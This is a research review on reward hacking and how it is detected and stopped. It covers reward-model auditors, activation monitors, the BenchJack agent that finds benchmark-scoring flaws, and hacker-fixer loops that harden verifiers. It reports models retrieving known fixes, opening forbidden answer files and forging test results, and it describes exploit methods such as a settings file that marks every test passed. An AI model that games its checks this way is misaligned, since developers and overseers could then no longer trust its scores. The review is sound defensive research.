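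Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attacker no longer succeeded. Models trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training. The method mainly misses answers that fool both reward models, because the two models don't disagree about them and the attacker isn't rewarded for finding them.

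### How well activations reveal exploits

The usual measure of a detector like the Auditor is its AUC, which here is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen genuine answer above a randomly chosen exploit. Guessing gives 0.5. The Auditor's AUC was 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for padding and 0.84 for code gaming, so it ranked such pairs wrongly about 16% to 21% of the time. Beigi and colleagues also report error rates, but these can't come from the same test set as the AUCs, and it is unclear which set is more like the answers the Auditor scores during training.

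The activations contain information that the score lacks. In a test from the Llama-2 experiments, the researchers chose 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The reward model's averages for the two groups were almost identical, at 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4, reading only the text, rated the genuine answers at 0.78 and the exploits at 0.34. The Auditor's averages were further apart, at 0.82 and 0.19.

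The genuine answers came from the human preference data and the exploits were known hacked responses, so the two groups may have differed in style as well as honesty. An Auditor that had partly learned to recognize an answer's source would do well on this test. It might then mark down good answers from the model in training, because that model and the Hacker start from the same initial model.

Other researchers have found exploits in a reward model's activations without training a Hacker. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained the reward model to compress each answer, keeping only the information that predicts human preferences. They then measured how far each new answer lay from the answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning, allowing for the normal spread of those answers. They flagged an answer if the probability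 of a distance that large arising by chance was below a threshold, such as 1%.

Exploits consistently appeared as outliers across four language models and 15 datasets, while normal answers stayed close to the original ones. This approach needs no examples of exploits, but it would probably miss an exploit that resembles ordinary answers, which is the kind the Hacker's training favours. The InfoRM row in the table shows an earlier version of this reward model, without the penalty for outliers that Miao and colleagues added later.

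A detector can also use the activations of the model that writes the answers. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained a detector on two versions of each of three small models, one fine-tuned on examples of reward exploitation and the other on ordinary instructions. They then tested it on versions fine-tuned on mixtures of both kinds of data. Its classifications agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, with F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) between 0.76 and 0.95. However, the detector had learned to distinguish which version produced an answer, which isn't quite the same as identifying whether a particular answer was an exploit.

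### Exploits spread further than detection

A model that learns to exploit one reward often starts exploiting others. In the Llama-2 experiments, training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its rate of sycophancy in conversation from 36.2% to 58.7%. A Hacker trained on sycophancy gamed 28.3% of coding tasks, up from 4.2%.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports the same result from independent experiments. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained in the Countdown-Code environment, its rate of reward exploitation on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, rose from 3% to 38%.

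Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle. The target number was in a file the model had been told not to read. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of runs in which it opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When the trained model was then given chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file, without further training, it opened that file 99% of the time, compared with 30% for the original model.

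Detection transfers less well between types of exploit. An Auditor trained on sycophancy had an AUC of 0.77 on padding but only 0.58 on code gaming. One trained on padding had an AUC of 0.55 on code gaming, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training on code gaming gave 0.62 on sycophancy and 0.59 on padding. When Beigi and colleagues plotted the reward model's activations, sycophantic and padded answers overlapped almost completely, while code gaming formed its own cluster. The overlap may arise because sycophancy and padding both make an answer seem more helpful.

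Beigi and colleagues also argue that an Auditor trained on one exploit helps suppress the others. With the sycophancy Auditor, the final model gamed 48.2% of coding tasks, compared with 61.3% under ordinary training. But the penalty for drift alone brought the rate down to 48.5%. Training with the Auditor also includes such a penalty, so the Auditor may have contributed very little to the drop. The evidence is much better for sycophancy and padding. An Auditor trained on padding brought sycophancy down to 42.1%, compared with 58.3% for the penalty alone.

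So a developer who wants to stop code gaming probably needs examples of it. Beigi and colleagues also trained a single Auditor on all three exploits, and it worked nearly as well as the specialized ones, with 39.2% sycophancy and 21.4% code gaming.

### Whether a frozen Auditor stays reliable

The Auditor stops learning before the final training begins. Beigi and colleagues argue that this is safe because the Auditor has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it, and ordinary training puts milder pressure on it. A frozen Auditor also gives the model a stable reward.

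By the paper's own formulas, the pressure to fool the Auditor doesn't look much milder for the final model than for the Hacker. For an answer with a reward of 0.9, raising the Auditor's rating from 0.21 to 0.89 was worth about 0.72 to the Hacker and, with γ at 2, is worth about 0.67 to the final model. The final model's penalty for drifting from its starting point is also half as large, since β is 0.05 instead of 0.1. And because the Auditor no longer adapts, a trick that fools it once will keep working. However, the final model's learning rate is half the Hacker's, which may limit how well it learns to fool the Auditor.

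The results offer some indirect support for the claim. If the final model had learned to get flattery past the Auditor, the sycophancy test would probably have shown it. But the researchers didn't measure the Auditor's accuracy on the final model's answers. They could do this by having people label a sample from late in training and recalculating the AUC. Without that, they can't rule out that the model found an exploit that none of the three tests measures.

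*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a separate study of monitors used in training, found that a monitor's accuracy measured beforehand poorly predicted how well it would work.

Reading a frozen model does remove one way to evade detection. A model in training can change its own activations, and some models learn to hide misbehaviour from a detector that reads those activations. But the model in training can't change how a frozen reward model responds to a given text, so to evade detection it has to change the text. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had already trained a model to correct its factual errors using rewards read from a frozen copy of the original. The complete system made 58% fewer false claims, though only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making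 fewer errors in the first place.

Fel and colleagues ran the closest independent test of a frozen detector. In the number puzzle, they had a separate frozen model read each run and subtracted its detector's score from the reward. Cheating almost disappeared, and the model solved more than 95% of the puzzles honestly. In the chess task, it opened the forbidden file in at most 0.4% of runs and solved 71% of the puzzles honestly, up from 26% for the original model. So a frozen detector can remain effective when a model is trained against it, at least when the task has an honest solution the model can learn.

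It held up less well when the detector supplied the entire reward. Fel and colleagues trained two models to avoid harmful answers, using a detector on a frozen copy of each. At first, the harmfulness score on a standard set of harmful requests fell from about 0.7 to 0.01. With much longer training, the answers turned into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals. The detector correctly rated these as harmless, but they were useless to anyone asking a question. The Auditor's reward is less exposed to this problem because R still has to be high, but R is also the score that the Hacker learned to exploit.

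### Limits of the experiments

Beigi and colleagues tested language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on three known exploits. They mostly measured how well the method suppresses these exploits, though they say it can also discover new kinds. Stronger models may find subtler exploits, which may require a larger Auditor. The size needed already varied among the three, with detection levelling off at 25 million parameters for padding, 35 million for sycophancy and 50 million for code gaming.

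Some of the measurements also depend on other models. GPT-4 labeled which coding solutions counted as gaming, and the disagreement between people and Llama 405B in the Adv-RM study shows how far a model's judgments can be from human ones. The hidden tests are firmer evidence because the final model has no access to them during training. The Auditor's advantage over ordinary training was much smaller on those tests, at 35.8% against 34.2% in the Llama-2 experiments.

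The Auditor also needs access to the reward model's activations. The developer has this, but an outside auditor who can only submit answers and see their scores does not. In many agent tasks, a test script sets the reward, as in the calendar example. A script has no activations, so an auditor has to read its code or try to break it.

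## An agent that searches benchmarks for ways to cheat

An auditor can attack a scoring script before anyone uses it to test an agent. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues released BenchJack, a coding agent that audits benchmarks this way. It follows a fixed sequence of instructions to read a benchmark's code, look for flaws in the scoring, and build an exploit that aims for the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. It came close to a perfect score on nine of the ten benchmarks the researchers gave it.

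### Misplaced trust in SWE-bench

SWE-bench, one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source project. The agent submits a patch, a set of changes to the project's files. The benchmark applies the patch inside a container, an isolated environment that works like a separate computer, and runs the project's tests there. The verifier then reads the results from the log.

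The benchmark first restores the original test files, so editing them achieves nothing. But it leaves other files that the patch adds, which can include a settings file that the testing program loads automatically. Nine lines in that file are enough to make the program report every test as passed. In the calendar example, the test that expects 29 days would stay unchanged and still fail, but the log would record a pass.

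The flaw is that the verifier relies on results produced in an environment the agent can alter. Better tests wouldn't help, because the exploit works whatever the tests check. BenchJack confirmed the exploit on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which people had screened for quality.

### Eight classes of flaw

BenchJack uses Wang and colleagues' eight classes of flaw to guide its search. The examples in the table come from the benchmarks it audited.

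| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent and the verifier share an environment | SWE-bench Verified runs the agent's patch and the tests in one container |
| The agent can reach the answers | NetArena publishes 5,000 questions and their answers alongside its code |
| The verifier runs the agent's text as code | AgentBench does this with some answers to database questions |
| A judge model can mistake the agent's answer for instructions | WebArena puts the answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it starts and ends |
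| The verifier matches text too loosely | WebArena often accepts any answer containing the right word, so a list of every number up to 999 answers many counting questions |
| The scoring logic has gaps | Terminal-Bench counts a task as solved if the log contains no test results at all |
| The verifier trusts output that the agent could have produced | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file that the agent can write in advance |
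| The agent has permissions it doesn't need | AgentBench's database environment can control other containers on the host machine |

The classes overlap, so Wang and colleagues' counts for each class are approximate. For example, they use the SWE-bench exploit to illustrate a shared environment in one place and list it under trusting the agent's output in another. Flaws can also combine with each other. Unneeded permissions rarely break a benchmark by themselves, but they can let an agent use a small flaw to take control of the whole machine.

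The researchers also wrote a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark designers. One of the easiest checks is to run an agent that submits nothing. Any task that gives it a score above zero has a gap in its scoring logic.

### From reading code to running an exploit

BenchJack starts by mapping the evaluation. It finds the command that launches the benchmark, the code that calculates the score, the files that define the tasks, and the environment where the agent being tested works. It marks each point where something under that agent's control reaches the verifier, and it lists every task.

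The agent then scans the code for flaws, one class at a time. For each class, it records whether the flaw is present, absent or uncertain, and cites the file and line as evidence. It also rates each flaw's severity and notes which tasks it affects. Conventional code scanners help with part of this work, such as finding every line that runs text as code, but they are poor at spotting logic errors.

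In the last stage, BenchJack writes an exploit, runs it against the benchmark, and revises it to beat as many tasks as possible. BenchJack labels flaws found only in the scan as unverified, because the language model may have misunderstood the code or another check may block the exploit. An exploit that runs and gets a high score is much stronger evidence that the flaw is real, and the score also shows how many tasks the flaw can be used to beat.

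An exploit like this would prove little if it used powers that only a developer has, since anyone who can edit the verifier can get a perfect score. BenchJack's instructions therefore require it to launch the benchmark with the official command, without changing the benchmark first. It has to use the benchmark's standard agent if there is a working one, and otherwise an agent with no more tools than the benchmark's own examples. The exploit can use only the information and actions available to a model during a run, and it can't depend on a mistake by the person running the benchmark. A script sends the agent prepared replies in place of a real model.

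BenchJack didn't follow these rules everywhere. Some WebArena tasks use a model as a judge, and the script that stood in for the tested model also answered the judge's calls, so it marked its own answers correct. A real model under test couldn't do that, so the WebArena score is somewhat inflated. But most of the exploit relied on opening the answer files in the browser, which a real agent could do.

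### Many small flaws and a few large ones

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws across the ten benchmarks and built a working exploit for each benchmark. The lowest score was on AgentBench, where the exploit worked on all 300 database tasks and none of the other 603.

Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. In one Terminal-Bench task, an arithmetic game, the test ran the agent's answer as code. This flaw was serious, but the designers could fix or drop the task with little loss to the benchmark. Terminal-Bench also let agents replace programs that the tests would later rely on, which made every task exploitable. Wang and colleagues found relatively few cases where the agent and the tests shared an environment, but those cases tended to affect whole benchmarks. Gaps in scoring logic were more common and usually needed a separate exploit for each task.

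The number of flaws in a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how much to trust its scores. A benchmark with 30 flaws that each affect one task may be more trustworthy than one with a single flaw that affects every task.

A flaw in one task can also compromise the scores of others. OSWorld tests how well agents use a desktop computer, which runs as a virtual machine. One task's verifier took text from that virtual machine and ran it as code on the computer that does the scoring, so an exploit could overwrite the scores of all the remaining tasks.

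### Repairs that held and repairs that didn't

Wang and colleagues gave each exploit and the list of flaws to a second coding agent, which repaired the benchmark. Almost none of the old exploits worked afterward. BenchJack then searched the repaired benchmarks again.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks beaten at first | Tasks beaten after one round of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | Very long coding projects | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
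| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | 74 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 241 of 241 | 228 of 241 |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 79 of 88 | 79 of 88 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs | 500 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| NetArena | Managing networks | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 of 5,030 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Longer coding tasks | 731 of 731 | 171 of 731 |
| AgentBench | A mixture of agent tasks | 300 of 903 | 135 of 903 |
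| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 369 of 369 | 29 of 369 |
| WebArena | Browsing the web | 812 of 812 | 52 of 812 |

The second FrontierSWE result is less reliable than the others. The proper software images were unavailable, so most tasks ran in a nearly empty substitute, where some test scripts crashed before reaching the repairs. Wang and colleagues say the exploit also works when the repairs do run.

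The failed repairs mostly blocked one way to cheat and left others open. For SWE-bench Verified, the repair rejected any patch that contained the settings file or a few similar files. The new exploit hid the same trick in an ordinary part of the project that the tests load. For Terminal-Bench, the repair put a secret random code around the test output so that an agent couldn't insert its own results. But the agent had full control of the container, and the new exploit replaced the program that ran the tests, so the forged results appeared inside the secret code.

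Both benchmarks still ran the tests in a container that the agent could alter. More patches of the same kind are unlikely to fix this design flaw. AgentBench ran answers as code, which was a fixable bug. The fix made the verifier read answers only as plain values, such as numbers and text, and it held. The 135 tasks that BenchJack exploited afterwards were in another part of the benchmark, where the first exploit had scored nothing.

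Wang and colleagues conclude that repairs hold best when the verifier reads data from a container, process or user account separate from the agent's. Separation isn't always enough. The MLE-bench repair moved the private answers out of the agent's container, but BenchJack still beat 74 of 75 competitions. The competitions reuse public data, and many test questions had kept their original IDs, so the exploit could look up the answers online.

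*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) points out that separating the containers also isn't enough to prevent cheating when the verifier has to run the submitted code. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark framework, SplitBench, to address this problem. One environment runs the agent's code on each test's inputs and returns the outputs. A trusted program outside that environment holds the expected answers and compares the outputs with them. In the calendar example, the first environment would receive "February 2028" and return a number, but the correct answer of 29 would never enter it, so an agent that took over that environment would still have to work out the answer.

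Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. On ordinary attempts, the new verdicts matched the original ones 98.7% of the time. The researchers then had attackers target the converted tasks with access to all the scoring code except the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of their attempts. Most of the successful attempts exploited weak tests already present in the original benchmarks, which separation would not fix.

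### What a rate of zero means

Wang and colleagues continued with the four benchmarks whose first repairs had worked best: AgentBench, SWE-bench Pro, OSWorld and WebArena. After three rounds of repairing the benchmarks and searching them again, BenchJack could beat fewer than 10% of the tasks on each, and none on OSWorld or WebArena.

The researchers describe these four as better designed, which is probably right. But they chose these benchmarks because the first repairs had held, so the later success isn't an independent test of whether good design makes repairs last.

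A rate of zero means only that BenchJack found no more exploits. Its results depend on the coding agent it runs on, which was Claude Code in these experiments, and on a list of flaws drawn from past incidents. A stronger model or a longer search might find other exploits. On AgentBench, an earlier search probably missed the flaw behind the 135 later successes, because the affected checks had always run in the agent's own environment.

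A repair can also lower the rate by making a task impossible. One OSWorld repair automatically gives zero on any task whose expected answer comes from the agent's virtual machine. This stops an agent from forging the answer, but an honest agent would also get zero. In MLE-bench, the one competition that BenchJack failed to beat after the repairs had a gold-medal threshold equal to a perfect score. The repair required entrants to score above the threshold, so nobody could win gold. Wang and colleagues count this as a repair that worked. Later systems check that legitimate solutions still pass, and also test repairs against stronger attackers.

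### Whether ordinary agents use these flaws

Unlike an ordinary agent, BenchJack was told to cheat, and its attacks used knowledge of the verifier. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't show frontier models using these exploits in ordinary runs, and that some might be hard for a model to come up with. The gap between what BenchJack can exploit and what an ordinary agent would exploit could be large. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), three models that were told to cheat but couldn't see the verifier beat only 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

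Ordinary agents do cheat on these benchmarks, but mostly by looking up the answer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, audited 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. An auditing agent found that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix. It usually found the fix on the public web and sometimes in the project's stored history, so it had no need to forge test results. When Cursor closed off both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

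Forgery does happen occasionally. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revised the benchmark by cutting off internet access and giving each patch its final score in a fresh container. Some agents that could no longer download software they needed built a fake version of it outside their patch. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in 3 of the 642 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and a model called Inkling did something similar. All of these solutions passed in the agent's own container and failed in the fresh one. Ordinary agents do sometimes benefit from a shared environment, then, but far less often than BenchJack's near-perfect scores might suggest.

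*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) put the solutions and tests for 89 tasks in a folder that the agent could open, and used a program to record whether it did. Without any warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of runs. This fell to 15.9% with a general warning to avoid unintended shortcuts, and to zero when it was told not to open solution or test files. The notice in the folder only described the contents, so some of the unwarned agents may have seen nothing wrong with reading them. That explanation fits Gemini 3.1 Pro less well. It opened the files more often after the general warning, in 59.8% of runs compared with 47.7%, and still did so in 16.3% of runs when told not to read the folder.

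Removing the answers protects the score, but it doesn't necessarily stop agents from looking for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 difficult tasks with no internet access and no leaked fixes to find. Eight of the models still searched for the fix on at least some tasks. The ninth, Claude Opus 4.8, did almost nothing that Gui considered suspicious, although it had often looked up fixes in Cursor's tests.

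Telling models to work independently seems to reduce their attempts to find or recall existing solutions more than cutting off internet access does. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. The models made such attempts in 60.7% to 90.1% of runs with internet access and in 58.7% to 91.0% without it. When the researchers told them to work out the solution independently, the rate fell to between 9.4% and 14.2%.

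## Repeated attack and repair of automatic graders

BenchJack's repairs often blocked one exploit but left another available, and a few made tasks impossible for honest agents. Zhong, Segal and colleagues addressed both problems in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (June 2026) by attacking each repaired verifier again and keeping a repair only if honest work could still pass. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues published a stronger version of this method in October, in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*.

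### The hacker, the fixer and the solver

The loop uses three agents. Before it starts, one of them, the solver, gets up to four honest attempts at the original task. If all four fail, the researchers drop the task, since they could not tell a bad patch from a task that was too hard.

In each round, the hacker has up to three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task, and it can read summaries of failed attempts. When an attack succeeds, the fixer studies the transcript and edits a copy of the verifier to block the exploit. The solver then attempts the task honestly. The loop keeps the patch if the solver passes; otherwise, it discards the patch and gives the fixer a record of what went wrong. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in one round, or after ten rounds.

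In the calendar example, the hacker might first edit the test file. Once the fixer blocked that, the hacker might hard-code the answer for 2028, which the fixer would block by adding a test for 2032. If the fixer instead required the exact wording of the reference solution, the solver's own leap-year rule would fail, and the loop would reject the fixer's patch.

Several rounds of attack and repair are necessary because many tasks have more than one exploit. One task in SETA, a large collection of automatically generated command-line tasks, requires a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by running a dummy process, and by replacing the program that reports resolutions with a script that prints the three expected lines. Checking that the program is genuine would stop only the last exploit.

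### Why the hacker can read the verifier

An agent in training or under evaluation normally can't see the verifier's code. Zhong and colleagues let the hacker read it so that a weak hacker could target particular checks instead of guessing at them. Patching a flaw found this way also protects against an agent that finds the same flaw without seeing the code.

They tested this on KernelBench, a benchmark that asks agents to speed up small GPU programs called kernels. The reward is a reference program's running time divided by that of the agent's program. One hacker saw in the code that it could raise this ratio by slowing the reference program down. It found that program in memory and made it do useless calculations before every timed run, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Hackers that could read the code used this trick twice, while blind agents, which could also have thought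 of it, never did in 49 attempts on that task.

An agent that reads the code can also find exploits that a blind agent would not, such as overwriting an internal variable by name. The hacker was instructed not to pursue these. The researchers also recommend withdrawing access after the eighth round, so that the last rounds test the verifier against blind attacks.

### Fixes that spread between tasks

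All the KernelBench tasks in the study use the same scoring code. An agent can cheat on any of them by replacing the timing function with one that always returns zero. Without a way to share patches, 100 fixers would each have to invent the same defence, so the researchers gave them a shared store of patches. A fixer adds a patch to the store when it would help other tasks. When new patches arrive, the next round skips the attack and the fixer imports them.

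Fixers working on 45 tasks made 171 changes to the shared store. The final verifier for task 001, which asks for a faster way to multiply square matrices, contained defences from 13 other tasks and none from its own. Sharing defences works only for code that tasks have in common, so it can't supply a test specific to one task, such as the missing 2032 test for a calendar program.

### A verifier that rejected everyone

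To measure the result, Zhong and colleagues collected 15 published KernelBench exploits and had Gemini 3.1 Pro try to reproduce each one without seeing the verifier, for 133 attacks in total. Gemini 3.1 Pro is stronger than Gemini 3 Flash, which acted as hacker and fixer. An attack succeeded if the verifier accepted the output as correct and reported a speedup of at least 12 times.

At first 62% of the attacks succeeded, and by round 8 none did. Attacks without any hint about known exploits also fell to zero, from 76% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 61% for Claude Opus 4.7. However, the final verifier also rejected every honest solution. The researchers then relaxed two of its rules and applied the same change to the verifiers from earlier rounds. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro:

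| Round | Known exploits that worked, before relaxing | Honest solutions accepted, before relaxing | Known exploits that worked, after relaxing | Honest solutions accepted, after relaxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0% | 41% | 98% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 11 | 0% | 94% | 0% | 98% |
| 13 (final) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The failure occurred because the researchers had used the benchmark's reference solution as the solver to save time. That solution never calls `load_inline`, the standard function for adding custom GPU code, even though the task's instructions demonstrate it. It therefore kept passing after the fixer broke that function while blocking exploits.

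In round 11, the fixer happened to try an honest solution that used the function, saw it fail, and narrowed the rule. Over the next two rounds, it imported the broad rule again from other tasks, so the common store spread a bad patch as efficiently as good ones. The researchers solved the problem by showing the fixer one rejected honest solution and asking for the smallest change that would let that solution pass.

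Round 5 shows why an attack success rate means little without an honest solve rate. The verifier blocked 95% of known exploits, but it was also rejecting honest work. Once it accepted honest work, 41% of the exploits succeeded. By round 8, the fixer had added defences that didn't depend on the two bad rules.

On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, the solver was a language model, which caught many but not all bad patches. The share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In a task that involved debugging a logistic regression, the fixer compared the agent's gradients with a reference. This stopped agents from faking success but also rejected solutions that added regularisation, a common and legitimate change to the formula.

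Hardening also reduced attack success less than it did on KernelBench. The success rate fell from 39.2% to 16.7% for attacks made without hints, but only from about 50% to 39% for attacks based on known exploits. The most effective known exploit, which left a program running to replace the test script when it appeared, still worked in 72.9% of attempts after hardening. The tests ran in the agent's own container, the same design flaw that let BenchJack forge results on SWE-bench.

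### Moving the verifier out of reach

The October version begins by putting the verifier in a fresh container that the agent never enters. The system runs the reference solution once, notes which files it changes, and uses them to list the files to copy into the new container for scoring. In the calendar example, the system would copy the program but not the agent's edited test file.

Some training teams had already built barriers like this by hand. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a coding-agent training system that withholds the tests until grading and undoes any edits to them. Before adding these defences, the team recorded agents editing test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%.

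The list of files is part of the defence, because an overly permissive list can let a doctored program into the verifier's container. Zeng and colleagues let the fixer edit the list. When they froze it in a separate experiment, blind attacks succeeded about twice as often at the end.

A patch now has to pass three checks. First, a model rejects the patch if it removes a real test, hides the tests, or changes what the task requires. The system then reruns earlier honest solutions, all of which must pass. Finally, a new solver attempts the task without seeing the verifier or the reference solution.

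Running a new solver can reveal mistakes in the fixer's changes that don't show up with the stored solutions. In a task that asked for a command-line image classifier, the fixer limited the list of files sent to the verifier to those it expected. All 11 stored solutions passed. A new solver then wrote a launcher that failed because it needed a file that wasn't on the list. The fixer put that file back on the list and kept the rest of its defence.

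GPT-5.6-Luna hardened 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and three stronger models attacked the hardened versions. The table gives Claude Opus 5's success rate per attempt. Attackers in the hinted column had descriptions of eight known exploits but couldn't see the verifier.

| State of the verifier | Honest attempts | Blind attacks | Hinted attacks | Verifier-aware attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
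| Isolated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| After 10 rounds | 91.5% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Isolation accounted for about two thirds of the fall in blind attacks, before the loop had patched anything. It did almost nothing against an attacker that could read the verifier, where nearly all of the improvement came from the loop. After five rounds, the blind rate had almost stopped falling, while the verifier-aware rate was still dropping.

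Even so, Opus 5 could beat 71.6% of the hardened tasks at least once in three tries if it had the verifiers' code. Many benchmarks publish this code, so an agent with internet access might find it.

Honest solve rates fell much less than in June. On Terminal-Bench, they stayed within about two percentage points of their original levels across the three attacking models. The drop was larger on SETA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. The researchers counted every rewarded attempt as honest, so some of these losses may come from agents that had been cheating unprompted.

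### One repair or many

A developer could save effort by collecting many attacks first and repairing the verifier once. Zeng and colleagues tested this by gathering up to 15 successful attacks on each isolated task and giving them all to the fixer together. These are again the rates for Opus 5:

| Method | Honest attempts | Blind attacks | Verifier-aware attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repair, with the three checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
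| One repair, without the checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Up to 15 rounds, with the checks | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Up to 15 rounds, without the checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

Repeated repair blocked more attacks than a single repair, and one task suggests why. The agent had to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library. The hacker first submitted its own tests in place of the real ones, so the fixer wrote new tests that the agent couldn't replace. These used a comparison function from NumPy, a mathematics library, and the hacker disabled that function. The fixer then wrote its own comparison function, which the hacker overwrote from inside the running program. The single repair also added new tests, but it kept the NumPy function because none of the attacks collected beforehand had needed to tamper with it. Opus 5 beat the grader repaired once in three out of three attempts, and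 the repeatedly repaired grader in none.

The single repair cost about $0.24 per task in model fees and the full loop cost $1.45, so some of the difference in their results may come from the extra spending. Both are cheap compared with expert labour. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have adopted an earlier version of the loop to audit tasks.

The table also shows the effect of removing the three checks. Without any of them, repeated repair blocked slightly more attacks but rejected many more honest solutions, and most of the added rejections appeared within two rounds. Dropping only the stored solutions lowered the honest rate to 87.6%, while dropping only the new solver or only the review didn't lower it. The review is meant to catch patches that weaken the task, which would make it easier for honest attempts to pass.

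### Thirteen hackable tasks or forty-seven

Two papers appear to describe the same audit but report different numbers of hackable tasks. Of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, Zhong and colleagues counted 13 as hackable and Zeng and colleagues counted 47. Both papers report 3,632 successful blind attacks by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and both list 238 SETA tasks as hackable. For Terminal-Bench and its related benchmarks, the count is 85 in the June paper and 171 in the October paper.

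Zeng and colleagues give no reason for the change. They may have assigned the same attacks to more tasks, or added new attacks without updating the total. The overall share of hackable tasks also rose, from 16% to 22%. A small part of that rise comes from a smaller denominator, which was 1,968 tasks in the June paper and 1,860 in the October paper. The June total counted 108 tasks twice because the benchmarks overlap.

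An earlier description of the data, *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), doesn't settle the matter. It accompanied the public release of the attack records in April. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues ran more than 40,000 attacks on the 1,860 tasks and found 395 tasks with at least one apparent exploit. After more attacks and some checking by hand, they confirmed 331, including 14 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Zeng and colleagues' total of 409 exceeds even the 395 candidates, so they can't have reached it just by restoring the tasks dropped from the April release.

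The figure of 13 may be too low. The June audit had flagged 28 (36%) of the 77 Terminal-Bench tasks that Zhong and colleagues later hardened. When Gemini 3.1 Pro made three new blind attempts at each of the original tasks, it passed 55.8% of the tasks. A judge model decided that some of those passes were honest work, but the figure was still 46.8% after the researchers removed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also taken part in the audit, so new attempts by the same model were enough to find many more vulnerable tasks.

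*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how much the number of exploitable tasks found depends on the attacking model. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits in an average of 57.8% of the tasks per run, and in 35 of the 49 over three runs. Both models were shown part of the correct fix, labelled as the answer to avoid. When Sonnet 5.5 was not shown this, its average fell to 32.0%.

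The measured exploit rate also depends on what counts as an exploit. Sonnet 4's rate would have been 28.6% if Rajan had counted every patch that passed the tests, but on three of the tasks the only "exploits" that passed were the correct fix. Rajan therefore ran each patch alongside the correct one and counted it only if the two behaved differently. Under a stricter rule that the difference must appear on an input mentioned in the bug report, Sonnet 5.5's average falls to 21.8%. Terminal Wrench uses a looser standard. Its folder of successful hacks includes some that the dataset labels "non-serious", according to *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026).

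A count can also go out of date when maintainers revise the benchmark. Roth and colleagues used version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, in which the maintainers had revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review. A figure such as 13 or 47 out of 89 is hard to interpret without the benchmark's version, the attacking models, the number of attempts, the access the models had, and the criteria for counting a task. Such a figure is at best a lower bound, and it may not be even that if it includes false positives.

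### Whether a weaker model can protect against a stronger one

Zeng and colleagues argue that developers can use current models to prepare verifiers for future ones. Their best evidence comes from 295 tasks, across all three benchmarks, that Opus 5 could originally beat with blind attacks. After weaker models hardened these tasks, 201 of them resisted three more blind attempts each.

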